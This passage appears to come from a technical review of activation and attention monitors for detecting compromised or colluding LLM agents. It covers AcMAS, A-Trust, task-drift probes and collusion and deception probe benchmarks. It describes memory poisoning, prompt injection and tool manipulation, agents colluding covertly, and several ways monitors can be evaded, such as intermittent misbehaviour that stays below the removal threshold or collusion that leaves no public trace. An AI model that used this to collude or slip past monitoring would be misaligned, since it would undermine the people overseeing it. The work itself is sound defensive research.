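In the April version, Rose and colleagues propose adding an agent that knows the scheme but has been told not to take part. In the blackjack game, this would be a player who can decode the counter's remarks but bets normally. If the probe scored that player as high as the big player, it would be detecting knowledge of the code rather than its use.

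## Experiments with agents compromised by an attacker

The colluders in NARCBench had instructions to work against the rest of the group, but an agent that an attacker has compromised may have no such instructions in its context. If someone plants a false fact in its memory, the agent repeats it as true, so a probe trained on dishonesty has nothing to detect. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AcMAS, the anomaly detector that Mohsin and Rahman re-implemented. AcMAS avoids this problem because it only checks whether activations depart from normal.

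### How AcMAS measures distance from normal behaviour

The operator first runs the group without attacks and records one activation for each response, taken at the final layer and the last token the agent wrote. AcMAS scales these $M$ activations to length one and averages them into a prototype:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{h_m}{\lVert h_m \rVert}$$

When an agent later produces a response with activation $h$, its distance from the prototype is

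$$\delta = 1 - \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} \cdot \mu$$

and AcMAS flags the agent if $\delta$ exceeds a threshold, by default 0.12. Xu and colleagues call this cosine distance. That is exact only if the prototype has length one, in which case the threshold allows an angle of about 28 degrees. But an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than one. At a length of 0.95 the permitted angle shrinks to about 22 degrees, and below 0.88 AcMAS would flag every agent. The more varied the harmless runs are, the stricter the same threshold becomes.

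In synchronous groups, where all agents act in shared rounds, the prototype changes as the discussion proceeds. The new prototype is 70% the old one and 30% the average of the agents that AcMAS judged normal in the previous round. In asynchronous groups, where each agent acts whenever its next task is ready, the prototype stays fixed.

Like a probe, a prototype works only for the model it was built on. Xu and colleagues tested prototypes on GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but not on a group that mixed these models.

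Unlike a trained probe, AcMAS needs no examples of attacks to define its prototype, and its performance levels off at around 50 harmless runs. However, Xu and colleagues used a validation set with labelled attacks to choose the threshold. They picked the value that maximised F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). An operator who has never seen an attack could instead set the threshold at the distance that 1% of harmless responses exceed, but would then not know how many attacks the detector catches.

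### Results in five settings

The experiments cover three types of attack: memory poisoning, prompt injection with misinformation written to look like ordinary input, and tool manipulation, which alters what an external tool returns. The table gives F1 scores for synchronous and then asynchronous groups of agents, all running on GPT-OSS-20B.

| Benchmark and attack | AcMAS | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
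|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common-sense questions), prompt injection | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.35 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), prompt injection | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.71 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.33 |
| InjecAgent (tool use), tool manipulation | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.31 |
| PoisonRAG (document retrieval), memory poisoning | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.72 / 0.43 | 0.57 / 0.33 |
| HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts), memory poisoning | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.32 |

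G-Safeguard and BlindGuard treat the agents as nodes of a graph and their messages as links. Unlike BlindGuard, G-Safeguard learns from labelled attacks.

In synchronous groups, F1 exaggerates the gap between G-Safeguard and AcMAS. G-Safeguard still ranked the agents fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.94, against about 0.99 for AcMAS. Its F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which suggests that its threshold suited some runs but not others. In asynchronous groups, its AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.71. The graph method lost most of its signal there, which is unsurprising because it assumes shared rounds. Neither comparison shows that activations are better than text in general, because Xu and colleagues did not test an ordinary text classifier.

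AcMAS wrongly flagged 4–7% of harmless cases. These rates apply to single agents, so a harmless group of 80 would produce about four false alarms per round at 5%. Xu and colleagues report accuracy above 97% for groups of 8 to 80 agents, but accuracy is the share of agents classified correctly, and it stays the same however many false alarms a large group produces. (It is also a little higher than the 93–96% that the recall and false-alarm rates on the five benchmarks imply for synchronous groups.)

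The precision figures depend on how common attacks were. A precision of 0.95 with a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 5% is possible only if about half of the scored cases were attacks. If 1% were attacks, the same detector's precision would be 0.16, or roughly five false alarms for each attack it correctly flagged.

Xu and colleagues also removed or changed parts of AcMAS on synchronous HotPotQA. F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.89 without scaling the activations to length one, and to 0.87 without updating the prototype. It was 0.86 when reading from layers 10–14 and 0.71 from layers 1–4. The final layer therefore worked best here, although most researchers who train probes prefer the middle layers. The drop without updating is hard to reconcile with the main table, where F1 on HotPotQA was 0.93 for asynchronous groups, which never update the prototype.

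### What else distinguished the attacked agents

AcMAS can flag any difference that changes an agent's activations, so its results are only as reliable as the match between attacked and harmless agents. For prompt injection, Xu and colleagues say that the attacked inputs copied the format and style of the harmless ones. The match is much worse in their example of memory poisoning. The ordinary agent's system prompt tells it to answer a query and discuss the answer with the others, while the attacked agent's prompt tells it to answer from supplied passages and then convince the others.

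An honest agent given accurate passages and the same request to persuade might therefore be just as far from the prototype. Adding such agents to the harmless test cases would show how much of the 0.94–0.95 score on the memory benchmarks comes from the false information and how much from the different task.

### Telling the source from its victims

Xu and colleagues claim that the activations of compromised agents cluster, meaning that any two compromised agents in a group have activations closer to each other's than to an honest agent's. They also claim that corruption spreads, because a compromised agent's message becomes part of its neighbour's input and shifts the neighbour's activations too.

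If both are right, a high score shows that something has affected an agent, but not that the attacker reached it directly. In one of their examples, three agents must find the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. An attacker poisons the memory of the second agent, which reports England instead of Bloemfontein, and the third agent turns this into a wrong final answer. The second and third agents may both look abnormal, but replacing the third would not help, since the second would also mislead its replacement.

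The order of the alarms is one clue to where the attack began. Solomon and colleagues use this kind of evidence in their log-based system, where an LLM reads the events in chronological order and identifies the first agent that introduced the fault. A more direct test is to rerun the suspected victim without its neighbour's message. If the victim's distance returns to normal, the message was the cause. AcMAS uses neither method. It scores each agent separately and deliberately ignores who wrote to whom, so it is robust in asynchronous groups but lacks the information needed to trace an attack.

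The evidence for the two claims is thin. None of the paper's tables measures clustering, and the detector does not use it. Compromised agents might cluster only because they all received the same kind of planted text. As for spreading, honest neighbours that drifted far from the prototype would count as false alarms, but there were few of those, so either the drift is usually small or the labels treat misled neighbours as compromised.

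### Repairing an agent by steering its activations

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard cut a suspect off from the group, which can leave a task without someone to do an essential step. AcMAS instead moves the suspect's activation toward the prototype and generates the response again:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda(\mu - h), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\delta - 0.12}{0.35 - 0.12}$$

with $\lambda$ limited to values between 0 and 1. An agent at distance 0.20 gets a $\lambda$ of about 0.35.

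On HotPotQA, groups repaired this way produced a final answer in 96% of runs, compared with 68% under G-Safeguard. Their answers exactly matched the correct one 61.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% without an attack and 4.4% with an attack and no defence.

It is unclear why this works so well. At a distance of 0.35 or more, $\lambda$ is 1 and the prototype replaces the activation completely. The prototype is an average over many questions, so it can't contain Tolkien's birthplace. Xu and colleagues do not explain where the correct fact comes from. The repair might mainly suppress the planted text and let the model answer from what it learned in training. If so, it would fail for facts that exist only in the agent's memory, such as a customer's order number.

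### Activation changes when an agent reads outside text

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) compare a model with itself instead of with an average. They study task drift, in which outside text, such as a search result, leads a model away from the user's task. Their experiments use single models, but an agent in a group reads outside text in the same way.

The monitor first gives the model only the user's task, followed by a request to list everything it is about to do, and records the activation at the last token. It then repeats this with the retrieved document included, and subtracts:

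$$\Delta = h(\text{task and document}) - h(\text{task})$$

A logistic regression classifies $\Delta$ as clean or poisoned. The subtraction should remove much of what is specific to the agent's role, because the role is present both times. AcMAS does not make this correction.

This detector needs labelled training examples, but they don't have to be attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained it on documents into which they had inserted harmless instructions, such as trivia questions, and tested it on malicious requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). With the best layer for each model, the AUROC was at least 0.99 on all six models. Classifiers that read only the text did almost as well. On the same test set, the AUROC was 0.996 for the activation probe on Phi-3 14B, 0.988 for Microsoft's Prompt Shields and 0.974 for Meta's Prompt Guard. On a harder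 private set, the probe scored 0.934 and a proprietary text classifier scored 0.959. Retraining the probe on similar data raised its score to 0.989.

The probe seems to respond to more than the wording of an instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues compared documents that addressed a question to the model with documents that contained the same question as a natural part of the text. On Phi-3 3.8B, a probe at layer 7 could hardly tell the two kinds of document apart (0.577), but a probe at layer 23 almost always could (0.997).

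They also trained a small network that converts the two activations into a distance. On Mixtral 8x7B, the average distance was 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for poisoned ones. Old chat logs that the model was only supposed to summarise averaged 1.15, even though nobody had tampered with them. When the prompt strongly instructed the model to ignore all requests in the log, the average fell to 0.54. The monitor's distance for the same text therefore depends partly on the operator's instructions.

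But the distance did not indicate what the model went on to do. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the responses to poisoned documents into those that carried out the planted task, those that refused it and those that did not mention it. The average distances were similar for all three. The test is imperfect because the distances come from runs with the added request to list tasks, while the responses come from runs without it. Still, the result agrees with Kale and Vishwanath's finding that injection probes mainly detect the presence of an injection. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider this an advantage because, under their rule, outside data should never contain instructions to the model, whether or not it obeys them. They also say it is still unclear what the activations capture.

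That rule works for web pages but not for messages between agents. A planner sends a coder instructions that the coder is supposed to follow, so a monitor that applied the rule to every incoming message would flag every handover of work.

### Judging messages by the attention they receive

A-Trust, the method that He, Dai and colleagues (2025) present in *To trust or not to trust*, is meant for messages between agents. It uses attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the vector for the current one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own weights. For head $h$ in layer $l$ and a message of $n$ tokens, the method takes the weights $\alpha_i$ from the last token of the input to each token of the message and computes their geometric mean:

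$$a^{l,h} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i^{l,h} \right)^{1/n}$$

Averaging over layers leaves one number per head, or 32 for Llama-3.1-8B. Six logistic regressions use these numbers to estimate whether the message is factually wrong, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. He et al. trained them on messages that each had exactly one of these faults. If any of the six scores is above its threshold, the system withholds the message.

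The values $a^{l,h}$ depend on a message's length as well as its content. A head's weights sum to one over the whole input, so $a^{l,h}$ cannot exceed $1/n$, and doubling the length of a message halves this limit. If unclear messages in the training set tended to be long, the regression for clarity may partly measure length.

A-Trust also does not need the receiving agent's attention. By default, a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B reads the message along with the task, the conversation so far and a generic agent profile. He and colleagues used it to judge messages between GPT-4o agents, whose internals they could not see, and caught 79–89% of the malicious ones. Using a separate model avoids the problem of groups that mix several models. But it also means that A-Trust monitors only the transcript, using another model's internals to classify messages, so it can't detect anything that the sender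 keeps out of the message.

Across four benchmarks and three ways of connecting the agents, A-Trust caught 77–90% of malicious messages from Llama agents, while GPT-4o caught 50–68% when asked to rate the same six qualities. A-Trust also flagged 7–10% of messages in runs without an attack. That figure covers only questions the group answered correctly. It therefore excludes roughly 30–50% of the runs without an attack, probably the ones with the most confused messages.

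Factual errors were the hardest to judge from attention. At the chosen threshold, the regression for factual accuracy flagged 33% of the messages without factual errors. He et al. therefore sent uncertain cases to Gemini 2.0 Flash with access to Google Search, so part of the detection rate comes from web searches.

The system also removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries were flagged. This rule removed every malicious agent and no honest one. But the attackers in these tests misbehaved all the time. If the system flags 85% of malicious messages and 8% of harmless ones, an agent that alternated between the two would have about 46% of its messages flagged and would stay in the group. A colluding reviewer that writes short, clear and relevant approvals might never be flagged.

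### Unusual jobs that look like compromise

For AcMAS, the most common harmless anomaly is probably an agent doing unfamiliar work. Xu and colleagues tested this case by building the prototype from 100 harmless CSQA runs and applying it to agents that use tools in InjecAgent. It flagged every harmless agent. The table shows how the false-alarm rate changed as they added harmless runs from the new task.

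| Harmless runs added from the new task | CSQA to InjecAgent | CSQA to PoisonRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 83% |
| 100 | 100% | 19% |
| 150 | 70% | 8% |
| 200 | 16% | 7% |
| 300 | 7% | 6% |

The sudden drop follows from the formula. If the prototype is a plain average of all the runs, an agent's distance from it is the weighted average of its distances from the old task's prototype and the new one's. If these are 0.25 and 0.05, the agent's distance is 0.15 with equal numbers of old and new runs, still above the threshold of 0.12, and 0.117 with twice as many new runs as old, just below it. Discarding the old runs is faster, and Xu and colleagues estimate that 50–100 new runs are then enough.

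AcMAS can't make this adjustment by itself, because its automatic update uses only agents it has judged normal. When it flags every agent, it has none to update from. Someone then has to certify the new runs as harmless, and if an attacker is already active in them, the attack becomes part of the prototype.

Roles that appear in the harmless runs seem to cause much less trouble. AcMAS reached an F1 of 0.93–0.94 on the HotPotQA group, which has five specialised agents, from one that extracts names to one that writes the final answer. An operator could also keep a separate prototype for each role, or use autoencoders, as Solomon and colleagues do on logs. These networks learn to reconstruct the records of normal runs and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is poor, so they can represent several kinds of normal behaviour that a single average would merge.

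A trained probe handles unusual roles differently from AcMAS. Suppose a rare but legitimate role turns an agent's activation 31 degrees away from a prototype of length one, and an attack turns it only 22 degrees, in another direction. The distances from the prototype are 0.14 and 0.07, so AcMAS flags the legitimate agent and misses the attack. A probe trained on examples of that attack, with rare roles among both the attacked and the normal agents, could learn to use the second direction and ignore the first. But if a new kind of attack turned the activation 40 degrees in a third direction, AcMAS would catch it and the probe might not.

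Both approaches could flag an agent that reads an attacker's text but refuses to act on it, merely because it read the text. Xu and colleagues report no results for such agents, although Mohsin and Rahman later tested their own re-implementation of AcMAS on agents that refused.

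## Experiments that separate the instruction from the decision

In the experiments on NARCBench and AcMAS, only the agents that a monitor should flag had received secret or hostile text, so a monitor could do well just by detecting that text. Mohsin and Rahman built a benchmark to measure how far this explains the published results. Some of its agents are told to collude but refuse, others coordinate privately for honest reasons, and others decide for themselves whether to collude.

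### What each comparison can show

A colluder in NARCBench has received the instruction to collude, holds the goal it describes, and has decided to act on it, so a probe could be responding to any of the three. Mohsin and Rahman therefore attribute a result to one variable only if the groups differ in that variable alone, apart from what the agents write as a result of it.

| Comparison | What differs, apart from the agents' own writing |
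|---|---|
| Colluders and ordinary honest agents, as in NARCBench | Instruction, goal and decision |
| Colluders and refusers | Refusal note, goal and decision |
| Colluders and refusers, after deleting the instruction and private messages | Nothing |
| Colluders that acted and colluders that did not | Decision |
| Agents with a free choice that joined and those that refused | Decision |
| Agents with a fine-tuned goal and agents fine-tuned on honest replies | Weights, goal and decision |

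None of these comparisons isolates the decision perfectly. The refusers' prompts contain an extra note, which a probe could detect. Agents with a free choice do not choose at random, so whatever persuaded some of them to join may also affect their activations. The agents' own writing is another problem, because an agent that joins usually says so in the private channel, and that message stays in its context. When the agent next speaks in public, a probe could detect the written agreement instead of an intention.

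### Colluders and agents that resemble them

The committee episodes reuse the 50 NARCBench scenarios, but the groups have three to eight members, and between one and all but one of them collude. The selected agents get their extra text in the first, second or third of four discussion rounds. Until then, their input is the same as an honest agent's. After the discussion, the group votes between a fair option, which the evidence supports, and the target, which the colluders want.

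| Episode type | What the selected agents receive | Episodes | Runs where all selected agents voted for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | The collusion instruction and, for two or more, a private channel | 1,000 | 41% |
| Refusal | The same instruction and invitation, plus a note that they have decided not to go along | 300 | 4% |
| Honest coordination | A private channel and an honest reason to compare notes | 600 | 2% |
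| Open advocacy | A preference for the target, which they should disclose if they argue for it | 150 | 1% |
| Cost pressure | Nothing, but the chair publicly tells everyone that costs favour the target | 150 | – |
| Lone deceiver | The collusion instruction, and the information that nobody else has it | 300 | 43% |
| Ordinary discussion | Nothing | 700 | – |
| Free choice | The collusion instruction and invitation, and the freedom to decide | 900 | – |
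| Honest free choice | The honest reason, and the freedom to decide | 200 | – |

Mohsin and Rahman report that the benchmark has 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 code-review episodes. The committee types in the table add up to 4,300 episodes, so the 2,500 figure seems to leave out the ordinary discussions and both free-choice types. The main test counts all 1,000 collusion attempts as positive. Its 1,900 harmless episodes are the ordinary discussions, honest coordination, refusals, open advocacy and cost pressure.

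An earlier version of the benchmark had no refusers or other look-alikes, and a probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on it. But the probe scored failed attempts as high as successful ones, and it flagged every "colluder" that had no partner, which a detector of coordination should not do. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added the look-alikes. They also wrote every instruction in five wordings.

The refusers turned the colluders down in 681 of their 706 private replies. But an automatic check flagged 23.8% of the refusal runs as siding with the target, mostly because of private messages, and nobody reviewed these runs by hand. Even if 24% of the refusers had really been colluders, a perfect detector would still have an AUROC of about 0.88, so mislabelling on this scale can't explain the worst results below.

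The code-review episodes use the same types of agent in 36 scenarios, where a board decides whether to merge a flawed change. They include 504 collusion attempts, of which 316 succeeded. The main runs use Qwen3-14B for every agent. Mohsin and Rahman repeated the committee task with Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-24B.

They compare three probes that read the same activations and differ only in their training examples. The first follows the NARCBench recipe and contrasts colluders with honest agents in the same group. The second, the hard-negative probe, adds the refusers, honest coordinators and other look-alikes as negative examples. The third, the decision probe, contrasts agents that freely joined with agents that freely refused.

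### Votes that reveal the collusion

This benchmark counts collusion as successful when every colluder votes for the target, so a monitor can detect it almost entirely from the votes. A rule that flags any episode with a vote for the target has an AUROC of 0.990, but it catches no collusion before the vote because it has nothing to read. The AUROC of LLM judges that read the public conversation falls from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. On code reviews, where honest boards also approve some changes, the rule still has an AUROC of 0.98 after the vote but catches only 15% of collusion at a 1% false alarm rate.

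Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench has the same flaw because it scores the committees after the vote. The paper by Rose and colleagues is inconsistent about when the activations are extracted. According to its appendix on activation extraction, the committee probes average over rounds 1 to 3, before the agents vote in round 4, so those activations would contain no vote. But two passages about the dataset describe extraction in the final phase, when the agents vote.

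Even if the first description is right, the votes still affect the NARCBench result, because Rose and colleagues kept only committee runs where both colluders voted for the target. The AUROC of 1.00 therefore does not measure how well the probe detects failed attempts at collusion. Rose and colleagues did keep failed attempts in the six other task families, but there the probe reads each agent's final response. In the code reviews, every agent ends with a vote to approve or request changes, so that response may well include the vote.

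The remaining results come from before the vote and include failed attempts. The table shows the main ones for the committees.

| Monitor | Recall at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NARCBench recipe, trained on NARCBench | 7% | 0.76 |
| NARCBench recipe, trained on the new episodes | 6% | 0.78 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 20% | 0.68 |
| ModernBERT, a small fine-tuned language model | 18% | 0.72 |
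| Qwen3-14B as a judge | 10% | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Small-24B as a judge | 25% | 0.67 |
| Hard-negative probe | 86% | 0.99 |
| Decision probe with extra harmless examples | 45% | 0.91 |

### Published detectors flag refusers as readily as colluders

When Mohsin and Rahman applied the NARCBench recipe to individual agents, the probe's AUROC was 0.46, roughly chance, for colluders against refusers and 0.60 for colluders against honest coordinators. The probe had been trained only on colluders and agents without a private instruction, and it mostly detected whether an agent had such an instruction.

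They also re-implemented the detection step of AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations lie far from normal. They had publicly registered a prediction that it would respond to the instruction. Its AUROC was 0.930 for separating colluders from ordinary agents and 0.568 for separating colluders from refusers. At its own threshold, it flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary agents. The results barely changed when they read an earlier layer or defined normal by averaging over every kind of harmless message.

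If a planted instruction reaches 100 agents and ten obey it, a detector with these rates would flag about nine of those ten and 76 or 77 of the other 90. Only about one in ten flagged agents would have obeyed, which is no better than picking agents at random.

There are two objections to counting this against AcMAS. The first is that Xu and colleagues designed it to find agents that an attacker has reached, which includes refusers. That doesn't justify the alarms on honest coordinators, who received nothing hostile. The second is that Xu and colleagues have not released their code, so the re-implementation may be worse than the original. Its 19% false-alarm rate on ordinary agents, well above the 4–7% in their own tests, suggests this. A badly chosen threshold could explain the 19% but not the AUROC of 0.568, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

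Comparing colluders with ordinary honest agents also makes the test too easy. A classifier using only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size separated them with an AUROC of 0.883, but its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was 0.542.

### How the best probe recognises refusers

The hard-negative probe separates colluders from refusers perfectly. It catches 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and 70% at 0.1%. But a refuser's prompt contains the note saying that the agent has decided not to take part, so the probe could succeed by detecting an instruction without that note rather than the agent's decision.

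To test this, Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instruction, the note and the private messages from the context and recomputed the activations for the same public messages. The AUROC for colluders against refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in three registered replications, to 0.746 on code reviews, 0.797 with Mistral-Small-24B and 0.774 with Qwen3-32B. They had decided in advance to count a value of 0.75 or less as a replication, so only the code-review result qualified, though the uncertainty intervals of all three include 0.75.

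The probe was not trained on such shortened contexts and might fail on them for that reason, which weakens this test. However, the decision probe keeps an AUROC of 0.73 after the same deletion, so the deletion leaves some information that a probe can use.

A second test, which needs no deletion, uses the collusion runs in which the colluders neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of the runs where the colluders acted and 5% of the refusal runs. These inactive colluders behaved much like refusers, so behaviour is unlikely to explain the difference between 59% and 5%. Their prompts, unlike the refusers' prompts, had no refusal note.

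In the free-choice episodes, where all selected agents had the same prompt, the hard-negative probe ranked joiners above refusers with an AUROC of 0.86, so it responds to something related to the choice. But refusers' scores also averaged 2.17 standard deviations above those for harmless messages, compared with 4.92 for joiners.

### How much the public messages reveal

The hard-negative probe may outperform the text monitors by a large margin only because the text monitors miss evidence in the public discussion. Mohsin and Rahman therefore estimated how much evidence the discussion contains. They used Mistral-Small-24B to label which option each message argued for. On a sample of 60 messages, its labels matched the majority of three human readers 97% of the time. They then used a classifier to predict whether there was collusion from every member's position in every round.

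On the committees, this classifier caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 86% for the hard-negative probe. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target before the vote. The classifier caught none of these quiet attempts, while the probe caught 77%. On code reviews, where 52% of attempts were quiet, the classifier caught 36% of all attempts.

The classifier's 5% detection rate is a ceiling only for monitors that track who argues for what. Mohsin and Rahman call it a ceiling for any reader of the public record, but their word-frequency classifier caught 20% of the same attempts and their Mistral judge caught 25%. Other cues, such as tone or an odd choice of topic, must therefore carry some evidence.

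The quiet attempts are also less harmful, since most of them failed and they make up only 19% of the successful attempts. The 57% is therefore too high as an estimate of how often dangerous collusion leaves no public argument. A monitor should still catch failed attempts, because the same agents may succeed next time.

Even after these corrections, much of the hard-negative probe's advantage comes from the private instruction, which a monitor that reads only the public messages cannot access. Comparing the two kinds of monitor therefore partly measures the difference in what they have access to.

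### A probe trained on free choices

In the free-choice episodes, 1,802 agents joined the scheme and 560 refused. An agent counted as joining if it agreed in private or voted for the target. Under a stricter rule that required both, 674 agents counted as joining. Joiners and refusers had the same instruction, so the decision probe could not separate them by detecting the instruction.

| Test | Hard-negative probe | Decision probe |
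|---|---|---|
| Free choice: joiners and refusers | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Colluders and instructed refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with instruction and private messages deleted | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Colluders and honest coordinators, with the same deletion | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The 0.73 is weaker evidence than it seems for Mohsin and Rahman's claim that the activations contain the agent's decision. After the deletion, the model's input consists of the honest instructions and the public discussion, so its activations can't contain anything about a secret decision that isn't also in the public text. The result shows that colluders and refusers write somewhat differently and that the probe can use the difference. It also depends on how joiners are labelled. When Mohsin and Rahman labelled them by their votes alone, the 0.73 fell to 0.62, about the same as the hard-negative probe's result.

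The 0.98 result does not have this problem, but the joiners' private agreements were still in their context. The probe's worst false alarms were on honest coordinators, who also agree to things in private. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probe mainly encodes private agreement, more than covert intent.

The decision probe is still weak as a monitor. At 1% false alarms, its first version caught 19% of committee attempts. Adding harmless episodes without a collusion instruction to its training data raised this to 30%, and adding agents that freely chose whether to coordinate honestly raised it to 45%. Increasing the number of strictly labelled joiners from 160 to all 674 raised the first version's recall only from about 10% to 14%, and with looser labels, adding joiners gave no gain. The suspected limits are the strength of the signal in a model of this size and the choice of harmless examples.

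### A collusive goal with no instruction

If a probe responds only to the instruction's text, it should fail when the prompt doesn't contain that text. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by training the goal into the model. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-14B on the replies of colluders that had acted, after deleting the instruction from the context. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy on the replies of honest coordinators. They preregistered the analysis and the criterion for success.

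All agents then received the same honest prompt in ten scenarios that neither copy had seen in training. In a pilot, the agents with the implanted goal voted for the target 96% of the time, and the other agents never did. Although the hard-negative probe had been trained only on instructed agents, it separated the agents with the implanted goal from the honest copy with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe reached 0.928.

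The thresholds transferred badly. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms on the original episodes, the hard-negative probe flagged every run with the implanted goal, but also 21% of runs with the honest copy and 28% with the unmodified model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with the implanted goal.

The agents' public messages also revealed which of them had the implanted goal. A word-frequency classifier trained on these episodes reached an AUROC of 0.807. Mohsin and Rahman therefore repeated the test on messages written before any agent had argued publicly for the target. The hard-negative probe still reached 0.991 and the decision probe 0.891.

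A stricter version also stopped at the first private message that argued for the target, which left 133 messages from agents with the implanted goal. The hard-negative probe reached 0.970, so written private agreements cannot explain its success. The decision probe fell to 0.668 (interval 0.50 to 0.79). This fall is consistent with the decision probe having relied largely on those agreements, but 133 messages are too few to be sure.

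The test doesn't prove that the hard-negative probe detects a goal, because the copy learned to write like colluders and the probe may respond to some trace of that style in the weights. The honest copy controls for fine-tuning in general, but not for the tone of the replies. The goal is also cruder than ordinary collusion. The prompt contains no motive, so the model can only have learned to push the option that the evidence does not support.

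Other attempts to detect trained behaviour have had mixed results. Cooney and colleagues found that the standard deception probe performed close to chance on trained lies. According to Mohsin and Rahman, Boxo and colleagues (2025) got an AUROC of 0.50–0.57 when they applied general-purpose probes to a behaviour distilled into a model's weights, and Haralambiev (2026) found that a model trained to believe in its harmful goal can evade probes. The hard-negative probe had an easier task because its training examples came from the same kind of committee.

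### What happens when the direction is erased

A probe may detect something that plays no part in the behaviour. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by removing the component along the probe's direction from the colluders' activations as the colluders wrote. Collusion then succeeded in 26% of runs, down from 41%. With a random direction removed instead, the rate was 43%. The model therefore seems to use the probe's direction when it colludes.

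The reverse intervention, pushing refusers' activations along the direction, did not make them collude, even when the push was strong enough to garble the text. If the direction represented the decision to collude, we would expect at least some refusers to start colluding. The result fits better with the direction representing the goal or the instruction's content, which an agent needs in order to collude but can also ignore.

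When Mohsin and Rahman ran the monitor on the edited episodes, it still flagged all of them, even though the edits had damaged the colluders' use of the direction.

### An active goal, or a response to text

Mohsin and Rahman suggest that their probes mostly detect an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. This would explain why colluders and refusers are hard to tell apart after the instruction is deleted, since the deletion also removes the goal. It would also explain why the probes flag colluders that never acted and give high scores to agents whose goal came from fine-tuning. They present this as an interpretation they haven't tested directly.

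The hard-negative probe scored agents that freely refused more than two standard deviations above normal. If it responded only to goals an agent has not refused, these agents should have scored like any harmless agent. At least part of their score must therefore come from having read the instruction.

A simpler explanation is that the probe detects an instruction to collude that comes without a refusal note. This would explain the results of every experiment with instructed agents, including the high scores of free refusers, whose prompts had no such note. It can't explain the results for the fine-tuned agents, which had no instruction, so those need a second explanation, such as the trace of the colluders' writing style.

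The fine-tuned agents therefore provide the best evidence for a representation of the goal, but that evidence comes from one pair of fine-tuned copies and ten scenarios. The hard-negative probe seems likely to respond to both the instruction and the goal, though these experiments don't show in what proportion. The evidence for a representation of the agent's own decision is even weaker, because the context contained some written trace of the decision in every successful test of the decision probe.

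### The same question for single models

Deception probes for single models raise a similar doubt, since the standard recipe trains them on pairs that differ only in the instruction. When Kumar tested this on Gemma 3, the model gave the correct answer in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, despite being told to lie. The probe detected these examples about as reliably as the real lies. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.999 for the correct answers and 0.998 for the lies. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the state a deceptive prompt puts the model in, and notes that an intention to deceive would look the same. A model that is trying to lie can still give the correct answer by accident, for example if it is mistaken about the truth.

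Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told without being instructed to. The prompts gave the model a reason to mislead someone, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged which replies were misleading. A probe trained on these spontaneous lies detected instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999. A probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The two kinds of lie therefore have a lot in common in this model, but training only on instructed lies makes spontaneous ones harder to detect. When the probe trained on instructed lies also had to distinguish inventing facts from omitting them, it did no better than chance on spontaneous lies.

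*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a much more pessimistic result. Its detector ranked prompted lies above truthful replies to the same example 90–100% of the time, but did so for spontaneous lies only 53–72% of the time. Comparing replies within one example removes differences between scenarios, and those differences could have helped Luikham's probes. But they should already be detectable at the end of the prompt, before the model replies, and a probe for spontaneous lies reached only 0.604 there. Scenario differences therefore probably don't explain the whole disagreement.

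Sometimes a probe misses information in the activations because of the examples it was trained on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fits probes for the true answer to a question with two options. If the model always complies and answers truthfully in the training data, the true answer and the prescribed answer are the same, and the probe learns the prescribed one. It then scores near zero when the model has to answer falsely. Probes fitted to a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000. Training collusion probes on a better contrast might likewise recover a decision that current probes miss.

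Rewording or deleting text also lowers single-model results. Mohsin and Rahman report that AUROC fell by 10 to 30 points when Boxo and colleagues removed the words that stated the behaviour.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports an even cruder shortcut in six open models. The usual test compares the moment when an agent reads an injected instruction with other moments in attacked runs. Seven numbers describing conversation position and text length gave an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 on that test, with no model involved. Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these clean copies, and 98% of harmless notices in the attacker's format.

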